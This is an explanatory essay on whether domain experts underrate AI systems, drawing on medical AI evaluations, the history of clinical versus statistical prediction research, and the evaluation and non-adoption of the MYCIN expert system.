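# Why Domain Experts Underrate Imperfect AI Systems and What It Means for Capability Assessment

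## What counts as underrating an AI system

A domain expert is a person with recognised skill in a particular field, such as a radiologist, a virologist or a mathematician. When an AI system begins to do work in that field, governments, companies and forecasters ask experts to judge it, because they can tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct. These experts may know nothing about AI. Some observers suspect that they rate the systems too low, and that their opinions are still based on last year's system when this year's is already in use. Psychologists have studied a similar problem since the 1950s, comparing professionals' predictions with those of simple formulas and trying to explain why professionals kept preferring their own.

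Both underrating and overrating an AI system can cause harm. A panel of virologists that wrongly dismisses a model's knowledge of laboratory work may leave a dangerous capability without safeguards, while a hospital that believes an inflated rating may put patients at risk. But the suspicion that experts underrate AI systems is hard to test as it stands, because "How good is it?" is a loose question, and two experts who answer it differently may not disagree.

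### Five questions behind one opinion

Consider a physician who has tried a chatbot on a few cases and says, "I would not use it." She may be answering any of these questions:

1. How good is the system on average?
2. How bad are its worst errors?
3. Does it help a person at work?
4. Should anyone deploy it?
5. How good will it be in two years?

Her refusal can be a sound answer to some of these and a poor answer to others. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which primary care physicians had asked specialists for advice. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm. By those ratings, advice from the main AI systems compared could do severe harm, if followed exactly, in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as a missing test. The rates may be somewhat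 high because the automated grader often counted a step as missing when the advice implied it.

Even at the low end, about one case in 35, a physician has a defensible reason to keep such a system away from unsupervised patient care, and she may well be right to do so. She is right about its worst errors, but the evidence is against her if she also concludes that the leading language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) write worse plans than an ordinary colleague. In a randomised part of the same study, 101 generalist physicians wrote management plans with and without AI help, and even with help they scored below the leading models working alone.

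Her experience is also weak evidence about the future. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested language models on questions that most people find easy. One version of Anthropic's Claude Fable got 85.7% of them right on a single try, and a later version got 93.4%, making fewer than half as many errors.

A capable system may still fail to help the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to assess. Language models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than a control group using their usual methods, mostly internet search. Users often left out symptoms, and they sometimes left a model's correct suggestion out of their final answer. The models in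 that trial are now old, and Wu's physicians did benefit from a newer one. Still, anyone who judged the models only by the users' results would have greatly underrated them.

AI advice can do harm through automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given advice without planted errors. No group worked without AI, so part of the gap may come from the loss of good advice. One physician could both show automation bias and underrate AI, because underrating is a belief about the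 machine rather than a way of using its answers. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human judge over a more accurate algorithm.

The decision to deploy an AI system depends on its scores, but also on who checks the output, who answers for mistakes, and what happens if nobody uses the system. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) describe an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. Such an agent may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable without a person in charge. Because the decision also depends on values and circumstances, a refusal to deploy a system is never enough to show that an expert underrates it.

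### Measuring underrating and lag

An expert underrates an AI system when their estimate of its performance is lower than its measured performance. The error is the estimate minus the measurement, so an expert who expects a system to answer 50% of a set of questions correctly, when it answers 70%, is off by −20 points. A positive error means the expert overrated the system.

Subtracting measured performance from a rating makes sense only if both numbers refer to the same thing, and ratings often combine several things. In the experiments reported in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched image sequences in which an AI had to mark every person near a railway track, then rated it on a numerical scale. A miss lowered the rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person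 was easy to see. Ratings also depended on how dangerous the miss was. Such a rating combines average quality with the worst errors, so it makes no sense to subtract a detection rate from it.

Both numbers also need the same comparator, the standard against which someone judges the system. It might be perfection, the best specialist, the typical practitioner or no help at all. Wu and colleagues found that if the physician in each of their cases did nothing, there would be potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any language model they evaluated. A system that looks dangerous compared with a perfect physician can therefore look fairly good compared with no help. People also forget how often humans make mistakes. On the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, human testers got only 90.8% right, even after the researchers removed questions that too many testers missed.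 The five best models got 96% to 98% on a closely matched set.

A system's measured performance also depends on elicitation, the effort to get its best performance through prompts, tools and repeated tries. Wu and colleagues found that a prompt asking for more complete advice raised the scores of general-purpose models and lowered those of specialised clinical tools. Wherever the researchers had results from both manual and automated testing, scores were lower when testers entered cases by hand, although the two rounds were run on different dates. A physician who types a question into a website may therefore see a weaker performance than the published one, and her honest report of it will look like underrating.

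Lag is the time between a system reaching some level and experts saying that it has. If a system first matches the typical practitioner in January and the median member of a panel agrees in October, the lag is nine months. How much underrating a lag causes depends on the speed of progress. When accuracy rises by 20 points a year, an opinion nine months out of date is 15 points too low. If progress stops, experts who are just as slow to update eventually catch up, and their underrating disappears.

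### Calibration

Because an average can hide a lot, forecasters also look at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Rabanser and colleagues apply this to the confidence that AI agents express in their own work, so an agent that reports 80% confidence should succeed 80% of the time. The same test works for an expert's confidence in a system.

Suppose an expert reads 100 questions before an AI system attempts them. She gives the system a 90% chance of correctly answering each of the 50 that seem easy to her, and a 30% chance for each of the 50 that seem hard. Overall, she expects it to get 60 right.

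| Her stated chance | Questions | She expects | System A gets right | System B gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 45 | 30 |
| 30% | 50 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 75 | 60 |

She underrates system A by 15 points, and the whole error comes from the questions she thought were hard. Her total for system B is exactly right, but her calibration is worse. System B succeeds 60% of the time in both groups, so her estimate is 30 points too high for one half and 30 points too low for the other. These errors cancel out in her total, so a survey that recorded only the total would miss them.

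### Capability, reliability and uneven performance

Capability is what a system can do under good conditions, and reliability is how consistently it does it across repeated tries and varied cases. Kelly and colleagues measured both by running models repeatedly on 136 groups of four closely related questions. They counted a model as capable on a group if it succeeded at least once in sixteen attempts, and as reliable if it succeeded all sixteen times. The five best models reached 100% on capability and averaged 85.8% on reliability.

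Small error rates compound. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors had fallen at random, it would have come through sixteen attempts unharmed only about 70% of the time; it managed 92.4%, because its errors clustered on a few questions that it missed nearly every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed it by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points when every attempt had to succeed. Elicitation counts here as well. More computation before each answer took another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, from 35.3% to 67.6% on the strict measure, while its capability score stayed close to 100% throughout. (The researchers kept only questions that had tripped up at least one model, so ordinary easy questions would produce fewer failures.)

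Capability can rise without a matching rise in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid 2026 and found that accuracy rose substantially while reliability improved only a little. An expert who cares about reliability and reports that not much has changed may be right about that, but may still have missed a large rise in what the systems can do.

Judging either from a few trials is hard even in the simplest case. If a system gets eight out of ten questions right, that score barely distinguishes a system that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 70% of the time. The first will score eight or lower in about a quarter of such tests, and the second will score eight or higher in more than a third.

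AI systems are a more complicated case because their performance is uneven. They can do very well on one task and poorly on another that looks much the same. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* contrasts this with people, in whom one skill is often a fair guide to similar skills. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worst on the kinds of question people did best on. People had the most trouble with logical deduction and almost none with counting objects in a picture, while the reverse was true of models. One failure is also a poor guide to how a model will do on the next question. When one of the twelve best models made a mistake in a group of four related questions, it usually got only one of the four wrong.

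People expect AI systems to struggle with the same problems that humans do. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, against 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the problems they found easy, and overall its success had no relation to human difficulty. Participants predicted that it would do worse on the problems that were harder for humans, and they marked it down more sharply for failing an easy one. The expert facing system B makes the same mistake. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people also expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after they have seen evidence that they do not.

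Most participants in this kind of research are members of the public. A specialist knows far better than they do what is hard in her field, which could protect her from the error or make it worse.

### The claim in a strong form and a weak form

The strong claim is that domain experts systematically underrate AI. Across fields, systems and years, they estimate performance below what is measured and predict future achievements too late. The weak claim is that experts underrate AI under particular conditions, such as when they have just seen a glaring error, expect perfection, or last tried the system two versions ago. *The bias still making some experts underestimate LLMs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes one such condition: as models get smarter, people focus on the remaining flaws. The argument is based partly on the writer's own exasperation with AI coding tools, so it is only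 a hypothesis worth testing.

Stories about sceptics whom the next model proved wrong are weak evidence for the strong form, because people repeat those stories and forget the sceptics who turned out to be right. A fair test needs ratings collected before anyone knows the result. The strong form would be false if the errors in those ratings centred on zero, or if overrating were as common as underrating, and experts have certainly rated AI too highly in some cases. It would also be much less interesting if laypeople with the same information underrated the systems just as badly, because expertise would then not explain the underrating.

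Research on the public has also found people overrating AI systems. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected nearly 19,000 judgments in which people saw a model's answer to one question and predicted whether it would answer another correctly. When the stakes were high, brief exposure made people overconfident about the largest models. Dreyfuss and Raux had participants choose between a human and an AI sixty times, with feedback after each choice. The human was better on the easy problems and the AI on the hard ones, yet 34% of those who saw a humanlike version of the AI ended up choosing it for both. Judging a machine by what humans find difficult can evidently lead people to overrate it as well as underrate it.

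Testing the weak form requires experiments that change one condition and keep the system the same. Researchers might show one group of experts a glaring error and another group an ordinary one, with the same overall record in both. If the two groups gave the same ratings, researchers would remove that condition from the list. If the ratings differed, researchers would still have to compare them with the measured score to see which group was more accurate, because the lower rating may correct an overestimate. They also have to name the conditions before the score is known, since anyone can find a special circumstance to explain a low rating afterward.

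## How formulas compared with professional judgment

Long before there were AI systems to test, psychologists compared experts with mechanical methods, usually formulas that a clerk could work out on paper. In a typical study, a psychiatrist, a parole board or an admissions committee must predict from a file of facts how a person will turn out. In clinical prediction, a professional combines the facts by judgment, while mechanical prediction, also called actuarial or statistical prediction, uses a fixed rule. "Clinical" here applies to any field, so a bank's loan officer also makes clinical predictions.

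An online notebook, *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), explains the design with an imagined example. Doctors read electrocardiograms and say which patients have a heart condition that needs treatment within a year. Researchers ask the doctors which features of the chart they use, and fit a statistical model that predicts the outcome from those features. They then compare the doctors' and the model's predictions with what happened to the same patients.

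### From parole files to meta-analyses

Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, trace the first comparison of a formula with professional judgment to 1928. The sociologist Burgess checked the records of 3,000 people paroled in Illinois for 21 facts, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences. His formula simply counted the favourable facts. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the formula at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

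In 1943, Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that predicted first-year grades from an aptitude test and high school grades. The counsellors had both of these, plus other test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

A 1941 study by Wittman found a larger gap. It used a 30-item scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for about 81% of the 343 patients, and the psychiatric staff for about 45%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, some quite speculative, so the staff's observations were evidently useful even though their overall predictions were poor.

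The psychologist Paul Meehl collected about 20 of these studies in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method equalled or beat the professionals in every one. According to a later assessment, *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Meehl made the comparison a central question in applied psychology and analysed clinicians' reasoning even-handedly. His book alarmed many clinicians, and a rush of new studies followed.

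In a 1966 review, Jack Sawyer separated how people gather data from how they combine it. For example, an interviewer's impression comes from judgment, but once the interviewer records it as a rating, a formula can combine it with test scores. The method of combination turned out to matter more. In 1989, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, summarised the evidence in *Science*. Formulas had matched or beaten professionals in virtually all of the nearly 100 comparisons in the social sciences.

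In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published the main meta-analysis of how large the formulas' advantage was, and Grove and Meehl describe its design. It pooled the results of 136 studies of health or human behaviour, with 617 separate comparisons. Both methods had to make predictions about the same people. The formula never had information that the professional lacked, and in most studies the professional had more.

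On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. Depending on the analysis, they did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%. The professionals' experience made little difference. In the version that Grove and Meehl report, a substantial difference meant something like 60% of predictions correct against 50%. By that standard, formulas did better in 64 studies, professionals did better in eight, and the two were roughly tied in 64. The eight studies had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed them to chance and to the professionals having more information than the formulas.

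They also argue that ties should count in the formula's favour because formulas usually cost less. That makes sense for a hospital choosing a method, but cost doesn't affect which method is more accurate. A professional who expected a formula to do about as well as she did would have been right in nearly half of these studies.

Later meta-analyses found a similar pattern, with more variation. Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) studied predictions by mental health practitioners, using 92 results from 67 studies that spanned 56 years. Statistical methods were somewhat more accurate overall, and 13% more accurate in the most rigorous studies. The size of the advantage depended on the kind of prediction, the setting, the type of formula and the amount of information available.

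*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples from 17 studies of hiring and education. It measured accuracy as the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Formula | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Advancement at work | 0.42 | 0.36 |
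| Success in job training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Academic grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The gap for job performance is large, even though the experts knew the jobs and organisations. But a formula tends to predict better on the data used to build it than on new applicants. After the strictest correction for this, the formulas' advantage disappeared for advancement and for the "other" academic outcomes, though it remained for job performance. Some samples were also small. In one, of 38 graduate students, faculty judgments correlated 0.74 with later achievement and the formula 0.54.

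Formulas have a weaker record in medical diagnosis. *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) covers rules that estimate whether a patient has a particular disease. In the few studies available, the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. Usually, the method that ruled out the disease in more patients also missed more cases. According to the review, this is probably because doctors and rules draw the line between sick and healthy in different places. If so, the better choice depends on how much harm a missed disease does compared with an unnecessary test.

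### Why a crude rule can win

Most of these formulas relied on experts. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) argues that people, especially experts, are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. It cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors coded the features of each patient's biopsy and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had coded did predict survival.

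Dawes gives the example of choosing between two applicants to graduate school. One scored 750 on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admissions test, and has a grade average of 3.3. The other scored 680 and has an average of 3.7. The scales are so different that it is hard to say whether 70 extra points on the test make up for a grade average 0.4 lower.

An equal-weight model solves this by measuring both numbers in the same unit, the standard deviation, which describes how widely a group's scores spread around their average. Suppose the applicants average 650 on the test, with a standard deviation of 50, and 3.5 in grades, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first applicant's test score is 100 points above average, or two standard deviations. The model converts each number this way and adds the results.

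| Applicant | GRE | Grades | GRE, converted | Grades, converted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 750 | 3.3 | +2.0 | −1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 680 | 3.7 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +1.6 |

The model ranks B higher. If the test counted twice as much as grades, A would score higher, 3.0 to 2.2, so the weights can decide a close case between people with opposite strengths. The weights matter much less across a large group of applicants. Even if test scores and grades were unrelated, the totals from the two weighting schemes would have a correlation of 0.95. The correlation would be higher if applicants with good test scores also tended to have good grades.

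Dawes tested a simple formula on students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had already admitted. The formula gave equal weight to their test scores, their grades and the selectivity of their colleges. Its scores correlated at 0.48 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's own ratings. The committee's figure is uncertain because Dawes could use committee ratings for only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also chosen everyone in the sample, so its ratings probably varied less, which lowered the correlation.

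Equal weights even beat weights calculated from the data, which reached 0.38 when Dawes tested them on new students. Calculated weights are the best for the sample that produced them, but in a small sample they partly reflect chance. Dawes says researchers may need 15 or 20 cases for each variable before calculated weights do better than equal ones.

So a formula needs the right variables, but only roughly the right weights. It also applies those weights the same way every time. A committee member might be impressed by A's test score in the morning and by another applicant's grades in the afternoon, without deciding to change the standard. And a formula ignores whatever is not in it. Kuncel and colleagues think that experts may give too much weight to things that stand out, such as an applicant's manner, even if they are unrelated to later performance.

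A psychologist who tries to explain why a prisoner will or will not reoffend has to guess about future events, such as a lost job or a new friendship. Grove and Meehl point out that an actuarial table does not require those guesses, because similar things happened to the people in its past data and their average effect is already included in the percentages.

### A formula that beats the judge it copies

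Experts can be so inconsistent that a formula copied from their judgments is more accurate than they are. In *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970), 29 clinicians read patients' scores on a long personality questionnaire and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic, which was a milder diagnosis at the time. Goldberg fitted a formula to each clinician's judgments, without using the true diagnoses, to estimate how much weight that clinician usually gave to each score. He then used the formulas to diagnose the patients. According to Dawes, 26 of the 29 formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they were copied from, though Grove and Meehl say all 29 were. They add that the effect is small but has appeared in 15 studies of various tasks.

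The lens model, a way of analysing judgment that Kuncel and colleagues use, helps to explain this result. It breaks a judge's accuracy into parts, each of which is a correlation:

- P is how well the best formula predicts the outcome.
- M is how closely the judge's usual weighting matches that formula.
- K is how consistently the judge applies the usual weighting.
- I is insight: how far the judge's departures from the usual weighting follow what the best formula fails to predict.

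The judge's accuracy is then

P × M × K + I × √(1 − P²) × √(1 − K²).

A formula copied from the judge is perfectly consistent and has no special insight, so its accuracy is P × M. Suppose P is 0.6, M is 0.9 and K is 0.8. The copy scores 0.54. The judge scores 0.43 with no insight beyond the formula, and would need an I of about 0.23 to match the copy. Kuncel and colleagues report that I is usually zero or very small. It was not zero among Goldberg's clinicians, whose departures from a simple formula contained some useful information. But most of the clinicians lost more accuracy through inconsistency than they gained from that information.

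Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three loan officers used the accounts of 60 firms to predict which would go bankrupt within three years. They got 74% right on average, and the formulas copied from them got 72%. Goldberg reanalysed the data, adjusting some very unevenly distributed financial ratios before fitting the formulas, and 72% of the formulas beat the officers. His reanalysis is weaker evidence than a new test would have been, because he made the adjustment after the first result was known. It also shows that a formula's performance can depend on the skill of the person who builds it.

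Dawes and a colleague had found that formulas with randomly chosen weights could do just as well as these copies, as long as each variable counted in the right direction. The copies' success therefore does not show that they capture an expert's wisdom.

### The broken leg

Professionals can reply that they know when to overrule a formula. In the best-known example, which came from Meehl himself, a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but then someone learns that he has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The formula has no variable for broken legs, so any sensible person would ignore its prediction.

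Each kind of exception may be rare, but there are many kinds, and together they could affect a lot of cases. Grove and Meehl begin their answer to this argument with the cases in which the professional and the formula disagree.

Suppose a professional and a formula make the same 100 yes-or-no predictions and agree on 80. They are equally accurate on those 80, and exactly one of them is right on each of the other 20. If the professional is right on 12 of the 20 and the formula on eight, the professional gets four more predictions right overall. But in the studies, professionals have rarely been more accurate than the formula. They must have been wrong in half of the disagreements when the two tied, and in more than half when the formula was more accurate.

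Professionals did not do better when they disagreed with formulas, and Grove and Meehl's explanation is that most exceptions are unlike the broken leg. A hip cast is easy to see and clearly keeps someone from going to the cinema. A parole officer who overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have matured may be wrong both about the prisoner and about whether that kind of maturity prevents crime. Professionals also remember the cases where they would have corrected the formula and forget those where they would have overruled a correct prediction.

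Clinicians' confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to overrule a formula. *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 mental health clinicians and found a correlation of only 0.15 between their confidence and their accuracy, though this was better than earlier researchers had assumed.

Still, the arithmetic does not show whether deliberate exceptions are a bad idea. Many disagreements with a formula happen only because the professional weighs the same facts badly or inconsistently, and these could outnumber a small group of good exceptions and hide their value. Grove and Meehl admit this, and in 1996 they knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggest overruling a formula only when the case for doing so is very clear. Later experiments test deliberate exceptions more directly by showing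 experts a rule's answer before they give their own.

### What the professions objected to

Grove and Meehl's article replies to 17 objections. They think that a few of them are interesting and most are confused.

One of the most common objections to formulas is that statistics describe groups, while a professional deals with a single person. Grove and Meehl imagine a patient who is considering a dangerous operation and asks how often it works. The physician who recommended it replies that the question is irrelevant because every patient is unique, an answer no sensible patient would accept. They also imagine a prisoner who is forced to play Russian roulette and can choose between a revolver holding one bullet and a revolver holding five. The odds matter to the prisoner even though the game will be played only once.

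They concede that this objection raises a real difficulty. A person belongs to many groups at once, and each has its own statistics. The estimate of Meehl's risk of dying within a year started at the rate for white men aged 75, rose when his heart valve disease was included, and fell when his daily five-mile walk was added. A very narrow group matches the person more closely but has too few people to give a stable percentage. Professional judgment has the same problem, because a clinician who relies on similar past patients also has to decide which ones count as similar.

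Other critics said the tests were unfair because clinicians might have beaten the formulas if they had learned from their mistakes. In another study by Goldberg, judges received immediate feedback on 861 cases and still did much worse than a simple formula with four equally weighted variables. Evidence from other studies is mixed, but feedback generally helped weak judges catch up with better ones and did not enable the better ones to beat the formula. Researchers could also use the same feedback to improve the formula.

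Grove and Meehl argue that very few clinicians in these studies beat the formula, so a clinician who believes she is an exception needs a record of her own predictions to show it. They also think that using a formula on patients unlike those it was developed on would rarely eliminate a large advantage, and that a clinic could easily check by counting the formula's successes and failures over a few hundred cases. A clinician's own habits also come from training and patients elsewhere, and usually nobody has checked those.

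Some professionals also objected on ethical grounds, because they felt that using a formula treats a person as an object. Grove and Meehl answer that a doctor who chooses penicillin because it works best in studies can still be kind to the patient. They add that professionals who use a less accurate method because it makes them feel closer to the patient are putting their own feelings ahead of the patient's good. This reply is strong when everyone agrees on what to predict, as with recovery from an infection, but weaker when people disagree. For example, a college may want to admit students who will contribute something other than high grades, and a formula that predicts grades more accurately won't settle whether it should admit them.

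Some objections were practical. Many professionals said that no formula existed for the decisions they had to make, and Grove and Meehl agree that they could not use one in those cases. Others said that formulas go out of date as the world changes. The reply is that people should recheck formulas every few years, and that a professional's experience goes out of date too.

Grove and Meehl also suspect unspoken motives, including fear of losing work, pride in professional skill and a general dislike of computers that compete with human minds. But they think the biggest cause was poor education. Many psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers did not know that anyone had done the comparisons. Grove and Meehl did not test these explanations.

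### Losing to a formula and underrating it

These seventy years of studies measured how accurate the professionals and the formulas were. They don't show whether the professionals underrated the formulas, because that would also have required asking the professionals how accurate they thought the formulas were.

Suppose a psychologist expects a formula to be right 65% of the time and herself to be right 75% of the time. The formula does get 65%, but she gets only 60%. Her estimate of the formula was accurate, but she overrated herself by 15 points and so wrongly preferred her own judgment. To change her mind, she would need to see her own score, since she already knows how good the formula is.

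Professionals who did not use formulas did not necessarily underrate them, because they may have had no suitable formula, never heard of the research, or objected on ethical grounds. Professionals have also accepted some formulas. For example, doctors routinely use the Apgar score, which gives a newborn zero, one or two points for each of five signs, such as heart rate and muscle tone, and adds them up with equal weights.

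The formulas were also very different from today's AI systems. Burgess's count answered one question, using facts that someone had already picked out of the file. A language model can answer thousands of kinds of question and often reads the file itself, so it can misread a note or overlook a symptom before it combines any facts. Formulas did well partly because they always gave the same answer to the same facts, which language models do not always do. Kelly and colleagues found that even a model that can answer a question may fail it on another try. Professionals therefore have more reason to worry about inconsistency in a chatbot than their predecessors had with a formula.

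The formulas stayed the same unless someone revised them, so a psychologist's accurate opinion of one in 1954 could still have been accurate ten years later. These studies therefore provide almost no evidence about whether experts' opinions lag behind changes in the systems they judge.

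## Why expert systems that performed well were not adopted

In the 1970s, artificial intelligence researchers tried another way to put professional knowledge into a machine. They built expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a set of rules and applied them to one case at a time. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist about how she made decisions, turned her answers into rules and ran test cases. When the program got a case wrong, the two revised the rules. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes the rules as rules of thumb, and its examples include the medical program MYCIN and the industrial program R1, later renamed XCON.

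A simplified rule for meningitis, an infection around the brain, might be that tuberculosis is a more likely cause if the patient had headaches for a week before coming to hospital. A program could also display the rules behind its advice. MYCIN's developers thought this would matter a great deal, because they believed doctors had rejected statistical programs largely for lack of explanations.

Several medical programs did well in tests, but hardly any doctors used them. Underrating explains this only if doctors thought a program was less accurate than it was and would have used it had they known better. A doctor may believe a program is accurate and still not use it because it is slow, because she fears a lawsuit, or because its rules are out of date. Sometimes nobody offers it to her. Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, two of MYCIN's developers, wrote in *The Problem of Evaluation* that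 many expert systems never got beyond informal test cases. In the early 1980s, almost nobody had formally studied whether the intended users would accept such a system.

### MYCIN and the blinded test

MYCIN recommended antibiotics for serious infections. A team at Stanford University developed it for bacteremia (bacteria in the blood) and then extended it to meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these patients before a laboratory has identified the microbe, so they choose drugs that cover the most likely ones. To determine which microbes to treat, MYCIN worked backwards from that decision to the rules that could settle it, then prompted the physician for the facts those rules needed. The physician typed short answers on a terminal.

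In MYCIN's first evaluation, five infectious disease specialists at Stanford reviewed its advice on 15 cases of bacteremia and approved of just under 75% of it. In the second, ten specialists, half of them from other centres, read the charts of 15 patients, and the approval rate was again about 75%. This disappointed the developers, who had wanted a majority of experts to approve in at least 90% of cases before any clinic used the program.

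The specialists in both studies knew they were judging a computer. Buchanan and Shortliffe saw signs that the first group applied different and perhaps stricter standards than they would have applied to a human consultant. In the second study, one specialist objected that the computer lacked an adequate sense of how sick the patient was, and that a doctor would have to see such a patient to judge. The developers also did not know what score a human expert would get.

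A third study, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), was designed to deal with both problems. It used ten difficult cases of meningitis, which a physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods had picked from hospital records. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a more junior specialist, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that the team used to run MYCIN. They could consult any books and take as long as they liked. Including MYCIN's prescription and the treatment the patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case.

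Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions. The prescriptions were in random order and a standard format, and the raters did not know that any came from a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the rater considered it either equivalent to his own choice or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" | Cases approved by most raters (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable microbe (of 10) |
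|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Junior specialist | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treating physicians | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty members, average | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN got the highest score, with 52 favourable ratings out of 80, and the best faculty member got 50. With ten cases, this is good evidence that the program was about as good as Stanford's specialists, but almost no evidence that it was better than the best of them.

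A later analysis of the same data was less favorable to MYCIN. The raters had written down their own treatments, and the analysis scored most of these using the other raters' judgments. Half of the raters scored higher than MYCIN. The raters may have had an unfair advantage, because they could have looked at the ten prescriptions before choosing their own.

The analysis also showed that two raters chosen at random agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable only 59% of the time. When experts disagree this much, nobody can reach 90% approval, however good the advice. Buchanan and Shortliffe came to see their 90% target as probably unrealistic, and concluded that evaluators should hide which advice comes from the machine and score human experts by the same standard. MYCIN's own developers had judged it too harshly, because they compared it with a level of agreement that human specialists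 did not reach.

These studies do not show how much knowing that the advice came from a computer lowered MYCIN's ratings. Its approval rate was higher when raters knew, about 75% compared with 65%, but the diseases, cases and raters all differed, so the comparison is weak evidence either way. More recent experiments isolate the effect by putting different labels on the same advice.

### Why doctors never used MYCIN

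No hospital ever used MYCIN routinely, because its developers decided not to introduce it. They explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that the program was ready for a clinical trial but that they expected doctors to find it unacceptable for practical reasons.

A consultation could take 30 minutes or even an hour when the shared research computer was busy. The doctor had to find a terminal, log on and type in laboratory results that were already stored on other Stanford computers. The team considered connecting the machines but lacked the resources, and the research computer would still have been too unreliable for a clinic.

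MYCIN also needed rules for other kinds of infection, but two of the project's infectious disease specialists were leaving Stanford. Funding for that work was hard to get, and the computer scientists had become more interested in building a new program that fixed the weaknesses in MYCIN's design. They stopped developing MYCIN in late 1978. Within five years, a new generation of antibiotics had changed the treatment of several common infections, and MYCIN's advice was badly out of date.

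Underrating explains very little of why MYCIN was not adopted, because doctors could not reject a program that nobody had offered them. The closest thing to underrating is that the developers believed most physicians were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, even though studies of prescribing had shown a need for help. The developers did not test this belief, but if they were right, the physicians were overrating themselves rather than underrating MYCIN.

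The same group's next program, ONCOCIN, gave advice on chemotherapy for cancer patients in experimental treatment plans. Stanford's oncology clinic began to use it on a limited scale in May 1981. The developers had studied the clinic's routine first. Doctors already filled in a paper form at each visit, and ONCOCIN replaced it with a similar form on a screen. Filling it in took five to seven minutes, and doctors could learn the system in half an hour. ONCOCIN shows that doctors at the same university were willing to use an expert system when it fitted into their work. The comparison doesn't prove that convenience made the difference, because the medical task was also different and the written treatment plans supplied many of the rules.

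### What physicians said they wanted

While developing ONCOCIN, the group also asked physicians what they would demand from a program that gave medical advice. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians, who rated possible requirements from −2 to +2. A positive average meant that they considered the requirement important.

| The program should | Average rating |
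|---|---|
| Explain its decisions to physicians | +1.42 |
| Be available at any time and place | +1.14 |
| Display common sense | +0.75 |
| Take little effort to learn or use | +0.35 |
| Never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |

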